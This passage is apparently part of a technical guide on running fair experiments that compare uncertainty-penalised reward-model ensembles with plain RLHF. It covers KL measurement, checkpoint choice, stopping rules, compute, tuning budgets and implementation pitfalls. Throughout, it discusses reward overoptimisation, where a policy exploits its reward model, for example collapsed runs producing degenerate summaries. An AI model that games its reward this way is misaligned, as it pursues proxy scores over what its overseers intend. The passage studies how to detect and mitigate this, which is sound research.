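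KL values also depend on the model they are measured from. On TL;DR, Ziegler and colleagues measured KL from a model whose sampling temperature they had lowered to 0.7, which concentrates its probability on likely words. They also usually started RL on summarisation from a pretrained model instead of one fine-tuned on summaries. A KL of ten nats in their setup is therefore not equivalent to ten nats from an ordinary SFT model.

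Within a single comparison this is easy to fix. After training, the experimenter samples responses from every arm to the same held-out prompts and averages the full-response log ratio between the trained policy and the same SFT model, whichever estimator each arm used in training. Coste and colleagues avoided the plain log ratio because of its high variance, but averaging over enough responses makes the estimate precise. In the example the log ratio has a standard deviation of 4.7 nats, so 500 responses give the KL with a standard error of about 0.2 nats.

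## Setting training length and picking the checkpoint

Even with matched reward models and a well-chosen β, the result of the comparison can depend on when the experimenter stops the runs. A penalised policy often moves away from the SFT model more slowly than a plain one, because the penalty grows as the policy drifts. A short run may then end before any benefit from the penalty appears, while a long run gives the plain policy time to collapse.

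Gao and colleagues found that without a KL term, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so its square root, d, grows at a roughly steady rate. Suppose both arms follow the same curve, gold reward = d · (1 − 0.5 · log d), but d rises by 1 every 1,000 steps in the plain arm and by 0.5 in the penalised arm. The penalty then only slows the policy down.

| Steps | Plain arm | Penalised arm | Penalised minus plain |
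|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.31 | 1.00 | −0.31 |
| 4,000 | 1.23 | 1.31 | +0.08 |
| 6,000 | 0.62 | 1.35 | +0.73 |

Both arms peak at the same gold reward, 1.36, but the penalty seems harmful at 2,000 steps and seems to more than double the gold reward at 6,000.

It is uncertain how much slower penalised policies are. In the TL;DR runs of Xu and colleagues, the pessimistic RM led to less drift than the ordinary one at β = 0 but slightly more at β = 0.05. Coste and colleagues saw policies move more slowly with their largest RMs, so they extended those runs from 3,000 PPO steps to 6,000, and the ensembles' lead over single RMs became clearer. That slowdown came from the size of the RMs, not from the penalty, but it shows how a fixed number of steps can hide a difference. Plotting KL against steps for each arm is an easy way to check whether penalised policies move more slowly.

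### What to hold equal

| Held equal | What the comparison measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | The effect of changing the reward in a fixed recipe | One arm may be unfinished and the other past its peak |
| Samples | What each arm learns from the same number of scored responses | The same, and it ignores the cost of scoring |
| Compute | Value for money | The answer depends on the hardware and code |
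| KL | Quality at a given amount of drift | A policy may not be the best one for its KL |
| Convergence | Where each objective leads if nobody intervenes | Runs are long, and without a KL term they may never settle |

The usual choice is to train every method for the same number of steps, but a "step" can mean either a round of generation or a gradient update. Coste and colleagues generated 256 responses per round, split them into batches of 32 and went through them four times, which makes 32 updates per round. Training for 3,000 steps would therefore use 768,000 responses if a step is a round, but only 24,000 if it is an update. Anyone who repeats such a run with different code should match the number of responses as well as the number of steps.

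Batch size matters for the same reason. On dialogue, Eisenstein and colleagues trained every policy for 20,000 steps, with a batch size of 32 for the two smaller RM sizes and 16 for the largest. Policies using the largest RMs were therefore trained on half as many responses. This makes comparisons between RM sizes harder to interpret, but it doesn't affect comparisons between a single RM and an ensemble of RMs of the same size.

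Methods trained for the same number of steps can also take different amounts of time. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for several methods on TL;DR with a 1-billion-parameter policy. The paper's own method, SignCert-PO, gives less weight to a response if a small change in the RM's final layer would flip whether training encourages or discourages it. The plain arm was Dr.GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. Plain training took 7.54 seconds per step, SignCert-PO took 7.47, and UWO took 7.48 with three 410-million-parameter RMs in place of one of 1 billion. AdvPO took 10.93, so it completes about 1,380 steps in the time that plain training needs for 2,000.

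Giving the plain RLHF arm extra steps to equalise compute can make it worse if it has already passed its peak. The compute budget should be a maximum, and each arm should be allowed to stop earlier.

Experimenters also need to define convergence. Ono and colleagues trained their Pythia policies for 2,000 steps and their Qwen policies for 500, because the proxy reward levelled off sooner with Qwen. A flat proxy reward is a reasonable sign that training has finished, but only if it is flat in every arm. Setting the length from the plain arm alone may stop the penalised arm too early.

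### One run or many

There are two ways to draw a reward–KL frontier. Coste and colleagues recorded KL and gold reward throughout training, so each run gave a whole curve. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy for 20,000 steps at each β and plotted only its final checkpoint.

Eisenstein and colleagues object to the single-run method because a policy that passes through 10 nats on its way to 50 may not be the best policy at 10 nats. Some of its KL may come from changes that don't raise the reward, and longer training with a larger β could find a policy with the same KL and a higher reward. This problem matters most if it affects the arms differently. For example, a penalised reward that is noisier than the plain one might push the policy in more useless directions early on, making the penalised arm's frontier look worse than it is.

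The problem may be small for gold reward, since Gao and colleagues found that gold reward at a given KL didn't depend on β. But they tested this with one policy size, one RM size, mostly default PPO settings and no ensemble, so the finding may not hold for a penalised reward.

The single-run method takes much less compute. Eisenstein and colleagues trained at five values of β on TL;DR and seven on dialogue, so one frontier took 100,000 steps on TL;DR and 140,000 on dialogue. However, an experimenter who tunes β for each arm has to train at several values anyway, and the only extra compute goes to running each one long enough to settle. If even that is too much, one extra run per arm can test the single-run method. The experimenter picks a β at which the policy settles at, say, 10 nats, and compares its gold reward with that of the checkpoint where a longer run passed through 10 nats. If the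 two agree in both arms, the single-run curves are probably good enough.

Training to convergence is hard on the plain arm at low β, because the policy has plenty of time to exploit its RM. On dialogue, with the smallest RMs, Eisenstein and colleagues got these final rewards from their larger evaluation RM:

| β | Single RM | Mean of a pretrain ensemble | Ensemble's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 1.22 | 1.57 |
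| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.75 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.51 | 0.07 |

Comparing each arm at its best β gives a lead of 0.32. Without early stopping, β is the main thing keeping the policy near its peak, so this comparison is fair to plain RLHF only if the range of β extends high enough.

### Final, peak or stopped by a rule

After training, the experimenter has to decide which checkpoint represents each arm. The following gold rewards are invented.

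| Steps | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain arm | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Penalised arm | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

The penalised arm scores 1.0 higher on final checkpoints, but the plain arm scores 0.1 higher on peaks. A team gets the final checkpoint if it doesn't look at a run until the end, and would need to know exactly when to stop to get the peak. Most teams are somewhere in between. If a stopping rule halts the plain run at 1,000 steps instead of 1,500, the plain arm scores 1.3, and if it halts the run at 2,000, the plain arm scores 1.1. The penalised arm's final policy is better in both cases.

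Ono and colleagues report both figures for their plain arm, which few papers do. These are win rates against human-written summaries on TL;DR, with the 1-billion-parameter policy:

| Method | Final checkpoint | Best during training |
|---|---|---|
| Plain (Dr.GRPO) | 21.0% | 55.8% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 62.1% |
| SignCert-PO's lead | 39.0 points | 6.3 points |

Stopping the plain arm at its peak would recover 34.8 points of the 39-point gap. Ono and colleagues note that SignCert-PO's final policy still beats that peak. This comparison supports their method better than the 39-point gap does, though the margin is only 4.2 points.

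The plain arm's best checkpoint also beats the final checkpoints of the other three methods that Ono and colleagues tested. AdvPO finished at 47.0%, BSPO, which tries to keep the policy among responses that its starting model would plausibly write, finished at 40.4%, and UWO finished at 6.1%. On final checkpoints alone, AdvPO and BSPO look like large improvements on plain training. Ono and colleagues give no best-checkpoint figures for these three methods, so it isn't clear how they would rank if every arm could stop at its peak.

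Reporting the peak of a training curve tends to overestimate performance, because the highest of 40 noisy measurements is usually above the true value at that point. Noisier curves inflate the peak more. All arms should therefore have the same number of checkpoints, scored on the same number of prompts. Choosing the peak with the gold RM also leaks information from the final judge into training decisions, so the result is an upper limit on what early stopping can achieve.

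### Stopping without gold labels

A realistic stopping rule can use only information a team would have during training. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, propose one based on how unusual the policy's responses look. They train an RM that compresses each response into a vector of 128 or 256 numbers before scoring it. They then compute the mean and covariance of these vectors for the SFT model's responses and measure each new response's Mahalanobis distance from that distribution, which accounts for how much the vectors normally vary in each direction.

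If the SFT vectors follow a normal distribution, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution. For vectors of 128 numbers, it averages 128 and exceeds about 168 only 1% of the time. Miao and colleagues flag responses beyond the 1% threshold and track the flagged share during training. A share well above 1% suggests the policy has started to exploit the RM.

Miao and colleagues used this measure to stop plain PPO runs early, with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy on AlpacaFarm and the helpfulness half of Anthropic HH. GPT-4 judged the stopped policies much better than the plain ones and also better than plain ones with a KL term, even though β had been chosen by hand from eight values between 0.0001 and 1. So a plain arm with a good stopping rule can be a stronger baseline than one with a tuned KL term. However, the rule requires an extra RM, and a policy that learned to write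 unusually good answers could also trigger it.

A simpler rule for ensembles, which nobody seems to have tested properly, is to train on the ensemble's mean and stop when the variance of the scores on new responses passes a threshold, such as twice its starting value. Coste and colleagues saw variance rise under mean aggregation, which suggests that the signal exists. This arm has the same information as the penalised arm but uses it only to decide when to stop. If the two arms do equally well, the disagreement between RMs is useful for stopping training and does not need to be subtracted from every reward.

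Whatever the stopping rule, the experimenter should fix its threshold before seeing any gold scores and apply the same rule to every arm, since the penalised arm might also benefit from stopping early.

### Why the stopped plain arm belongs in the comparison

A paper that claims to prevent overoptimisation should include an early-stopped plain arm, since stopping early also prevents overoptimisation and saves compute. Without that arm, a large final gap may exist only because the plain run was too long. The problem is worst when the plain arm also lacks a KL penalty. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), which introduced BSPO, omits the penalty from its "standard PPO" baseline, so the baseline's final score depends heavily on the length of the run.

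The best argument against comparing peaks is that teams often can't tell when to stop training. Coste and colleagues extended some runs to 10,000 steps, with β = 0.01 and 25% label noise, and the ensembles' gold reward stayed close to its peak. They conclude that ensembles remove the need for early stopping. A method that is safe to leave running is valuable if nobody can measure true quality, and a comparison of peaks would miss that benefit. The way to test this claim about convenience and safety is to compare the penalised arm's final policy with a plain arm stopped by a rule that uses no gold labels.

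Checking with people also takes less work than it sounds. Comparing ten checkpoints with the SFT model on 200 prompts each takes 2,000 judgements. At Gleave and Irving's figure of five minutes per judgement, that is about 167 hours, or 2% of the labour needed to collect 100,000 preference pairs. With 200 prompts, the standard error of a win rate is about 3.5 points, which is too large to find the exact peak but easily small enough to detect a fall from 56% to 21%.

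### What an ensemble costs in compute

An equal-compute comparison needs an estimate of how much an ensemble adds to a training run. A common rule of thumb is that a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations to process one token and 6N to learn from it. For the 1.4-billion-parameter policy of Coste and colleagues, with four PPO epochs, this gives:

| Part of the run | Operations per response token | Billions |
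|---|---|---|
| Generating the response | 2N | 2.8 |
| Computing its probability under the SFT model | 2N | 2.8 |
| Four epochs of training | 24N | 33.6 |
| Total without RMs | 28N | 39.2 |
| Scoring with five 44-million-parameter RMs | | 0.4 (adds 1%) |
| Scoring with five 1.3-billion-parameter RMs | | 13.0 (adds 33%) |

With the small RMs, equal steps and equal compute are practically the same. With the large ones, the single-RM arm also uses 2.6 billion operations to score responses, so the ensemble arm uses about 25% more compute in total. Matching that total would give the single-RM arm about 7,500 steps instead of 6,000.

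These percentages depend on the algorithm. If a GRPO run trains on each response only once, the total without RMs falls to 10N, or 14 billion operations, and the same five large RMs add 93%. A separate value model as large as the policy adds about 26N to the PPO total, so the large ensemble adds 17% instead of 33%.

The estimate also leaves out the prompt. Every model has to process it, so including it raises every operation count but doesn't change the percentages much. Operation counts are only a rough guide to time, since generating text one token at a time uses hardware much less efficiently than training does.

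Leaving out RM training is a more serious omission. Coste and colleagues trained each RM for five epochs on 46,000 pairs. If all responses are equally long, training five 1.3-billion-parameter RMs takes as many operations as the policy's computation for about 460,000 responses. For five 44-million-parameter RMs, the figure is about 15,000. How this compares with a 6,000-step run depends on what counts as a step. If steps are updates, the run uses 48,000 responses, and training the large ensemble takes far more compute than the run itself. If steps are rounds of generation, the run uses 1.5 million responses and takes much more compute than the RM training. A team that reuses the same ensemble for many runs can divide the RM training compute among them.

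Memory may be the tighter limit. At two bytes per parameter, five 1.3-billion-parameter RMs occupy 13 gigabytes, while one occupies 2.6. Sharing one base model between the RMs, as Ahmed and colleagues did, avoids most of the extra memory. Loading the RMs one at a time does too, but it slows each step, and an operation count doesn't include that delay.

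## Giving each arm equal tuning and the same code

Experimenters usually try several configurations for each arm and compare the best policy from each. The number of configurations tried is the arm's tuning budget. A penalised arm has λ to set as well as β, so it usually gets a larger budget, which tends to raise its best score even if the penalty does nothing.

### How extra tries become a false gain

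Suppose an experimenter trains the plain arm at four values of β, and the penalised arm at the same four values combined with three values of λ, which makes 12 configurations. Suppose also that all 16 policies are equally good, and that their win rates differ only through noise with a standard deviation of 3 points. That much noise is realistic, since a win rate measured on 200 prompts already has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If the noise is normal, the best result overstates the true win rate by these amounts on average:

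| Configurations tried | Excess in standard deviations | Excess in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 3.1 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 4.3 |
| 12 | 1.63 | 4.9 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 6.0 |

The penalised arm therefore starts 1.8 points ahead. It also wins the comparison 75% of the time, because it has 12 of the 16 runs.

Patterson and colleagues call this maximisation bias. They note that it is harmful in either direction, since a baseline with too many tries gets an inflated score, which can make a useful method look worthless.

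In practice, some configurations are better than others. Suppose their true win rates also have a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of 12 then scores about 2.5 points higher than the best of 4. Half of that lead is luck, and the rest is a real improvement from searching more configurations. But the plain arm might have gained just as much from eight more tries at its own settings, so the real improvement isn't good evidence for the penalty either.

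### What tuning did to earlier rankings

The best-known precedent comes from language modelling before transformers. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) used the same automatic tuner on the LSTM, a recurrent network from 1997, and two newer architectures that had beaten it in published results. The table gives perplexity (lower is better) on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text, for models of 24 to 28 million parameters.

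| Architecture | Earlier published result | After tuning by Melis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS cell, designed by automated search | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM went from last to first. It also did best on a second dataset of words, and nearly tied with the highway network on a third dataset, of characters. Some of the improvement came from changes to the models themselves rather than from tuning. Melis and colleagues think the highway network improved less because its inventors had already tuned it more thoroughly, which they describe as nearly unavoidable when people develop a new model.

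They also retrained the winning configurations with new seeds to check how much of their result was luck. The original winners were only about one standard deviation better than the average rerun. For one of the LSTMs, the tuner had run about 1,500 trials, and if all of those had been equally good, luck alone would have put the best one more than three standard deviations above the average. So the figures in the first table are close to a worst case, since luck matters much less when a few configurations stand out than when all are about equally good.

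Patterson and colleagues give a smaller example from Lunar Lander, a simple control task. They compare a supposedly new algorithm with DQN, a well-known one, using a public DQN implementation whose default settings came from another task. The new algorithm looks far better, but when they retune DQN for Lunar Lander, DQN improves greatly and the apparent advance disappears.

They suggest testing on a task for which the baseline's own developers have already tuned it. For plain RLHF, TL;DR is such a task. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) published a full set of PPO settings for it in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, including β = 0.05, a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and a million training episodes. They reproduced an earlier OpenAI result, and a judge preferred summaries from their best 6.9-billion-parameter policy to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. Starting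 the plain arm's search from these settings makes a weak baseline much less likely.

### Equal tries, spent where they matter

At a minimum, Patterson and colleagues want every arm to get the same number of configurations. In the earlier example, the plain arm would get 12 tries instead of four. Using all 12 on closely spaced values of β would probably waste most of them, so combining four values of β with three learning rates makes more sense.

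Tuning the learning rate only in the plain arm creates a new imbalance. A random search avoids this by giving each arm 12 random draws of β and the learning rate from the same ranges, with the penalised arm also drawing λ. The penalised arm then covers its larger search space more thinly, which fairly reflects the added difficulty of tuning another setting.

Some grids include λ = 0, but runs at that value belong to the mean-aggregation arm. If the experimenter also counts them for the penalised arm, that arm's best result can never be worse than the mean-aggregation arm's.

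*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark by Google researchers, is the largest published example of equal tuning budgets. It compares sixteen algorithms on TL;DR and Anthropic HH with 2-billion-parameter policies, using more than 3,500 training runs. (The number of algorithms varies within the paper, and its table of win rates has eighteen rows.) For each algorithm, the researchers tried three values each of the learning rate, the weight on the KL term and one hyperparameter specific to that algorithm. They chose the settings after talking to the methods' developers.

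These are some of the win rates against the SFT model, with a 7-billion-parameter model as the judge:

| Algorithm | TL;DR | Anthropic HH |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69% | 69% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |

REINFORCE's lead is striking because it is a much older and simpler algorithm than PPO. But an equal number of tries doesn't guarantee equally good tuning. PPO's third hyperparameter was the sampling temperature, with values of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, all above the 0.7 that Huang and colleagues used. Spangher and colleagues didn't vary PPO's clipping range or its number of passes over each batch. PPO's low rank may be accurate, but another choice of third hyperparameter could have narrowed the gap.

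On TL;DR with a learned RM, 12 of the 16 algorithms with published settings did best at the lowest learning rate tried, 10⁻⁷. Spangher and colleagues conclude that cautious updates work well, but the result could also mean that the range started too high, in which case the benchmark favours algorithms that tolerate a high learning rate. A grid with three values for each of three hyperparameters can't show which explanation is right, because 26 of its 27 configurations use the highest or lowest value of at least one hyperparameter.

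The budgets weren't quite equal either. Two of the algorithms had only two values for their third hyperparameter, which gave them 18 configurations instead of 27. Some of the best learning rates were 5 × 10⁻⁷, a value missing from the stated grid, so some algorithms may have had extra tries. Differences of this size matter little in a large search. With noise of 3 points, the best of 27 has only about a 0.5-point advantage over the best of 18, compared with 1.8 points for the best of 12 over the best of 4.

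### Expected best score

If the arms have already had different numbers of tries, the experimenter can still compare them at the same number by estimating how well each arm would have done, on average, if it had stopped after n random tries. Dodge and colleagues proposed reporting results this way in 2019.

Suppose an arm has N scores, sorted from worst to best as v₁ to v_N. If we pick n of them at random, the chance that vᵢ is the best of those picked is C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The expected best score is the sum of each vᵢ multiplied by that chance.

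Take these invented win rates:

- plain arm: 52, 55, 57 and 60
- penalised arm: 40, 44, 46, 48, 50, 51, 53, 54, 56, 57, 59 and 62

| Tries | Plain arm | Penalised arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.0 | 51.7 |
| 2 | 58.2 | 55.5 |
| 4 | 60.0 | 58.5 |
| 8 | – | 60.8 |
| 12 | – | 62.0 |

The penalised arm scores 2 points higher than the plain arm when we compare their best results, but 1.5 points lower when each gets four tuning tries. It needs about seven tries to match the plain arm's result from four.

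The method treats the results as random draws from the search space, which isn't quite true of a hand-picked grid. Luck still inflates both arms' scores, though by about the same amount when n and the noise are the same. With only four results, the plain arm's figure for four tries is its observed maximum, which is very uncertain. Running more tries for the plain arm is still better if there is compute for them.

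### Retesting the winners

The simplest way to remove luck from the reported scores is to retrain each arm's winning configuration with new seeds, test it on new prompts and report only the new scores. Both changes are necessary because reusing the seeds would preserve the advantage of a lucky training run, and reusing the prompts would preserve the advantage of a policy that happens to suit them.

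Retesting each arm's best configuration on five new seeds takes less compute than the search. At the 20 GPU-hours per run that Brown and colleagues needed for a 1-billion-parameter policy, searching 12 configurations for each of two arms takes 480 GPU-hours, and the retest adds 200.

Patterson and colleagues recommend this two-stage approach as a reasonable starting point, but note that the first stage can choose the wrong configuration. When the real differences between configurations and the noise both have a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of 12 configurations is on average 4.9 points better than a typical one, while the one the search picks is only 3.5 points better. The retest measures the chosen configuration accurately but tends to underestimate what the arm could achieve, and its narrow error bars don't include the uncertainty from the first-stage choice.

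One proposal is to run every configuration about ten times, then repeatedly resample those runs, each time averaging the scores for each configuration and recording the highest average. The spread of the recorded values shows how uncertain the tuned result is. However, the estimate is still too high, because it uses the same averages to pick the best configuration and to score it. An experimenter could avoid that by scoring the chosen configuration only on the runs left out of each resample, about a third of them. At 20 GPU-hours per run, ten runs of 12 configurations take 2,400 GPU-hours for each arm, so most academic groups will have to tune in two stages instead.

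A fair comparison needs both equal tuning budgets and a retest. A retest removes the part of the penalised arm's lead that came from luck, but not any real improvement that came from having eight more tries.

### Leakage through the gold RM

Experiments with a gold RM often use it both to choose the best configuration and to compute the final score. Coste and colleagues, for example, chose β by the final gold reward.

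The gold RM also makes errors. It may score a certain length or tone higher than people would, and some configurations will happen to produce it. Suppose these errors shift the scores of different configurations by a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of 4 configurations then gains 2.1 points on average from the errors, and the best of 12 gains 3.3. New seeds and prompts don't help, since the gold RM still makes the same errors.

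A penalty that works only when λ is chosen with thousands of gold scores may be of little use to a team that has no gold RM. The same is true of the plain arm's β, so the rule for choosing these values should be the same in both arms.

Choosing by the proxy reward avoids the leak but can be very unfair to the plain arm. In the TL;DR experiments of Huang and colleagues, two PPO runs with 1-billion-parameter policies reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85 nats. These runs scored higher on the training objective, even after the KL penalty, but the judge preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. Some of the summaries ran sentences together without spaces. Selecting the run with the highest training reward would have picked one of these runs. An uncertainty penalty that works makes such runs rarer, so this selection rule hurts the plain arm more.

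It is better to choose configurations with one judge and one set of prompts, then do the final scoring with a different judge and different prompts. The first judge could be a prompted language model or a few hundred human comparisons, which a real team could also afford.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, used cross-validation to deal with a similar problem. Their method trains a model on a mixture of old preference pairs and new ones that it labels itself. The mixing ratio is a hyperparameter that the baselines lack. They tried five ratios with one base model and six with another, and saw that trying several ratios could give their method an unfair advantage. So they chose the ratio on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark and tested it on Arena-Hard, then swapped the two.

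| Base model | Best share of old pairs on AlpacaEval 2 | Best share on Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 50% | 50% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10% | 10%, tied with 0% |

The same ratio scored best each time, so swapping the benchmarks did not change the reported scores. The benchmarks also used different language models as judges, so a shared quirk is less likely. With Zephyr, the best ratio scored 18.4 on Arena-Hard, compared with 13.0 for training on old pairs alone. The confidence intervals suggest that choosing the best of five would inflate the score by less than 1 point, so selection can't explain most of that gap.

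Both benchmarks scored the same trained models, so a ratio that had a lucky training run would do well on both. To rule that out, Chen and colleagues would have had to retrain with other seeds.

Tuning on TL;DR can't replace tuning on Anthropic HH, or the reverse, because the best λ may differ between summarisation and dialogue. Within one task, an experimenter could choose configurations with judge 1 on half the prompts, score them with judge 2 on the other half, then swap the roles and average the two results.

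### Does λ need tuning at all?

A larger grid for the penalised arm does the most harm when λ makes no difference, and Coste and colleagues got similar results with most reasonable values of λ. Trying three equally good values of λ at each β amounts to training with three seeds at each β and reporting only the best run.

If λ hardly matters, the experimenter can fix it in advance and tune only β, so that both arms get four tries. But the right value of λ depends on the scale of the rewards. One option is to set it from SFT responses before any RL, for example so that the standard deviation of the penalty is a quarter of the standard deviation of the mean score. This uses no gold labels or policy runs, and anyone can repeat it with other reward models. A quarter is arbitrary, so a half is also worth trying in a small pilot.

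Another option is to keep the grid but average over λ at each β instead of taking the best value. The plain arm then needs three seeds at each β, also averaged. Each arm uses 12 runs and is scored by the best of its four averages. If λ makes little difference, this comparison is fair and less noisy than one between single runs. If one value of λ is bad, it lowers the penalised arm's score, which a team that can't tune λ would want to know.

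Patterson and colleagues say that showing a setting doesn't matter requires testing many values across a wide range, and possibly on several tasks. The evidence so far doesn't cover that, and the dialogue results of Eisenstein and colleagues hint that the strength of the penalty can matter.

### Implementation details that can differ between arms

Even with equal tuning, the arms may differ in ways the experimenter didn't mean to test. Huang and colleagues list 25 details of the TL;DR pipeline, from the handling of long prompts to the starting weights of the value model. They used a single learning rate for SFT, reward modelling and PPO, at three model sizes with four seeds each. That makes their results easy to reproduce, although the two collapsed runs suggest the shared settings weren't ideal for the smallest model.

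These details seem the most likely to differ when someone adds an uncertainty penalty:

| Detail | Choice for TL;DR | How the arms can come apart |
|---|---|---|
| Response without an end-of-text token | Fixed score of −1 | The penalty lowers the other rewards but not this one |
| Zero point of the reward | Reference summaries average 0 | The code shifts the single RM but not each ensemble member |
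| Starting weights of the value model | Same as the RM | An ensemble offers several RMs to copy |
| Reward whitening (dividing by the batch's standard deviation) | Optional | The code for one arm turns it on |
| Dropout (switching off random parts of a network) | Off in all models | Some uncertainty estimates need it on |

RMs learn to score a response only at its end-of-text token, so an unfinished response has no meaningful score and gets a fixed −1 instead. An uncertainty penalty lowers the scores of finished responses but not this −1, which weakens the incentive to finish. Suppose a typical finished summary earns 0.5 in the plain arm, 1.5 more than an unfinished one. If the penalty averages 1.2, a typical finished summary earns −0.7, only 0.3 more than an unfinished one. With an average penalty above 1.5, the policy would earn more by never finishing. To prevent this, the experimenter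 can shift the penalised rewards so that SFT responses have the same average reward in both arms.

The zero point also affects the variance. Across four seeds, the average score that the 2.8-billion-parameter RMs gave to validation summaries had a standard deviation of 2.4, while the scores within a single RM had a standard deviation of only about 1.4. In an ensemble of these RMs, the free constant from the Bradley–Terry loss would therefore contribute more to the variance than differences over which summaries are good.

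It is easiest to initialise the value model from the same reward model in every arm. This still leaves a small difference between arms, because that reward model's scores predict the plain reward better than the penalised one. Training only the value model for a short time at the start of each run reduces this difference.

Huang and colleagues found that reward whitening led to shorter summaries and a lower win rate, but that summaries of the same length did about equally well with and without it. If only one arm uses whitening, a difference in win rate may come entirely from length.

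Methods that use dropout to estimate uncertainty need it on for the estimate, but PPO needs it off in the policy. Otherwise, the policy's probabilities change from one pass to the next and the KL estimate becomes unreliable. Code that switches all the models into the same mode will break either the uncertainty estimate or the policy training.

### When the set-up decides the winner

A recent case from RL on school-level maths problems shows how much such details can distort a comparison. In *Probe the Harness*, Pan (2026) tested SAN, a new method for training on samples from an out-of-date copy of the policy. The main baseline was truncated importance sampling, which corrects for the difference between the old copy and the current policy. SAN beat this baseline in two separate code bases. Pan then checked the scripts and logs line by line and found four problems.

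In the first code base, another baseline, PPO, compared the current policy's probabilities with recomputed probabilities from the same policy instead of those from the old copy. The ratio was therefore always 1, and PPO's clipping never took effect. With the most out-of-date samples, PPO ended at 10–28% accuracy, while a variant of SAN reached 75–77%. Truncated importance sampling, which used the right probabilities, reached 76–79%.

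The launch script also overwrote the data seed, but only for truncated importance sampling, so its three runs all used the same data order instead of different ones. With the correct seeds, SAN's average lead at a shorter delay shrank to 0.9 points.

In the second code base, the first 33 of 100 updates used the same batch. The baseline's reward fell to zero in all four runs, but SAN still performed well. After Pan fixed the batch problem, the baseline learned steadily and reached 67–68% on held-out problems. SAN reached 75–77%, so it still led by 7 to 10 points.

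The last problem was that two variants of SAN used formulas that differed from the written description. The scores stayed the same, but they did not show what Pan had thought.

*Probe the Harness* says that such details can reverse a ranking. Here they mostly turned a large lead into a tie in one code base and a smaller lead in the other. The baseline did pull ahead at a higher learning rate, by 83.7% to 73.3%, but with only one seed. The experiments also have nothing to do with reward models. The errors themselves are ordinary ones, though, and could easily happen in RLHF. Pan draws seven checks from them, which carry over to uncertainty penalties like this:

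| Pan's check | In a test of an uncertainty penalty |
|---|---|
| Compare the policy with the one that generated the data | Confirm that PPO's clipping takes effect in every arm |
| Print the full configuration of each run | Only the reward rule and the tuned settings should differ |
| Record which batch each update uses | Every arm should see the same prompts in the same order |
| Test each formula on a fixed input | Use a small set of scores with a known answer |
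| Find where the baseline is stable | Map the values of β at which plain RLHF doesn't collapse |
| Report differences seed by seed | Subtract the plain score from the penalised one for each seed |
| Read the code and logs against each claim | Check, for instance, that UWO subtracts the variance and not the standard deviation |

The five scores of response A from the first section can serve as a fixed test input for the UWO code. With λ = 0.5, the code should return 0.94. If it returns 0.80, it is dividing by k − 1 instead of k when computing the variance, and if it returns 0.97, it is subtracting the standard deviation instead of the variance.

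The best protection is to run all the arms from one code base in which λ and the ensemble size are settings. The experimenter can test this by running the penalised arm with λ = 0 and comparing it with the mean-aggregation arm on the same seed. The two should agree closely for the first few updates, but they may diverge later even if the code is correct. Melis and colleagues found that tiny differences in the order of calculations caused almost as much variation as new seeds did.

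### Settings inherited from the baseline

Sharing code usually means sharing default settings, and those may suit one arm better. Brown and colleagues ran KLQ, their alternative to PPO, in the open-source library TRL and kept its default hyperparameters for PPO. KLQ performed about as well as PPO, though at times slightly worse on HH. They find this promising because the defaults had been tuned for PPO, and they expect KLQ to improve with its own tuning.

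That is a reasonable argument, with two reservations. The defaults may not have suited PPO with these particular policies and reward models, in which case PPO was also running below its best, as DQN was on Lunar Lander. The algorithms also differed in more than the method under test. TRL's version of PPO rescales its advantages in each batch, a step the library's developers consider important, and Brown and colleagues had no equivalent for KLQ. This probably handicapped KLQ further, but nobody has measured by how much.

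If the penalised arm wins with a β and a learning rate chosen for plain RLHF, the result is more convincing than a win with its own tuned settings. If it loses or ties with the inherited settings, the penalty may have needed a different β.

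## Evaluating on summarisation and dialogue

Most tests of uncertainty penalties use one of two public datasets, TL;DR for summarisation or Anthropic HH for dialogue. A penalty can appear to help on one dataset but not the other, partly because the tasks differ and partly because researchers split the data, label it and judge the results in different ways.

### TL;DR

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) built the standard version of TL;DR at OpenAI for *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They filtered about 3 million Reddit posts, each with a summary by its author, down to 287,790, which they used as prompts for RL. For SFT they used only the 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. They also paid people to compare pairs of summaries, and released 64,832 of these comparisons. About two thirds of the SFT posts are about relationships, so TL;DR is a fairly narrow test of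 summarisation.

Later papers report different numbers of comparisons. *From r to Q* (2024) gives the original count of 64,832 and holds out about 5%. Huang and colleagues trained their RMs on 92,858, and *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists 93,000 for training and 86,000 for validation, some of them about news articles. If two papers both name "TL;DR" as their dataset, one may therefore have used about 50% more RM training data than the other.

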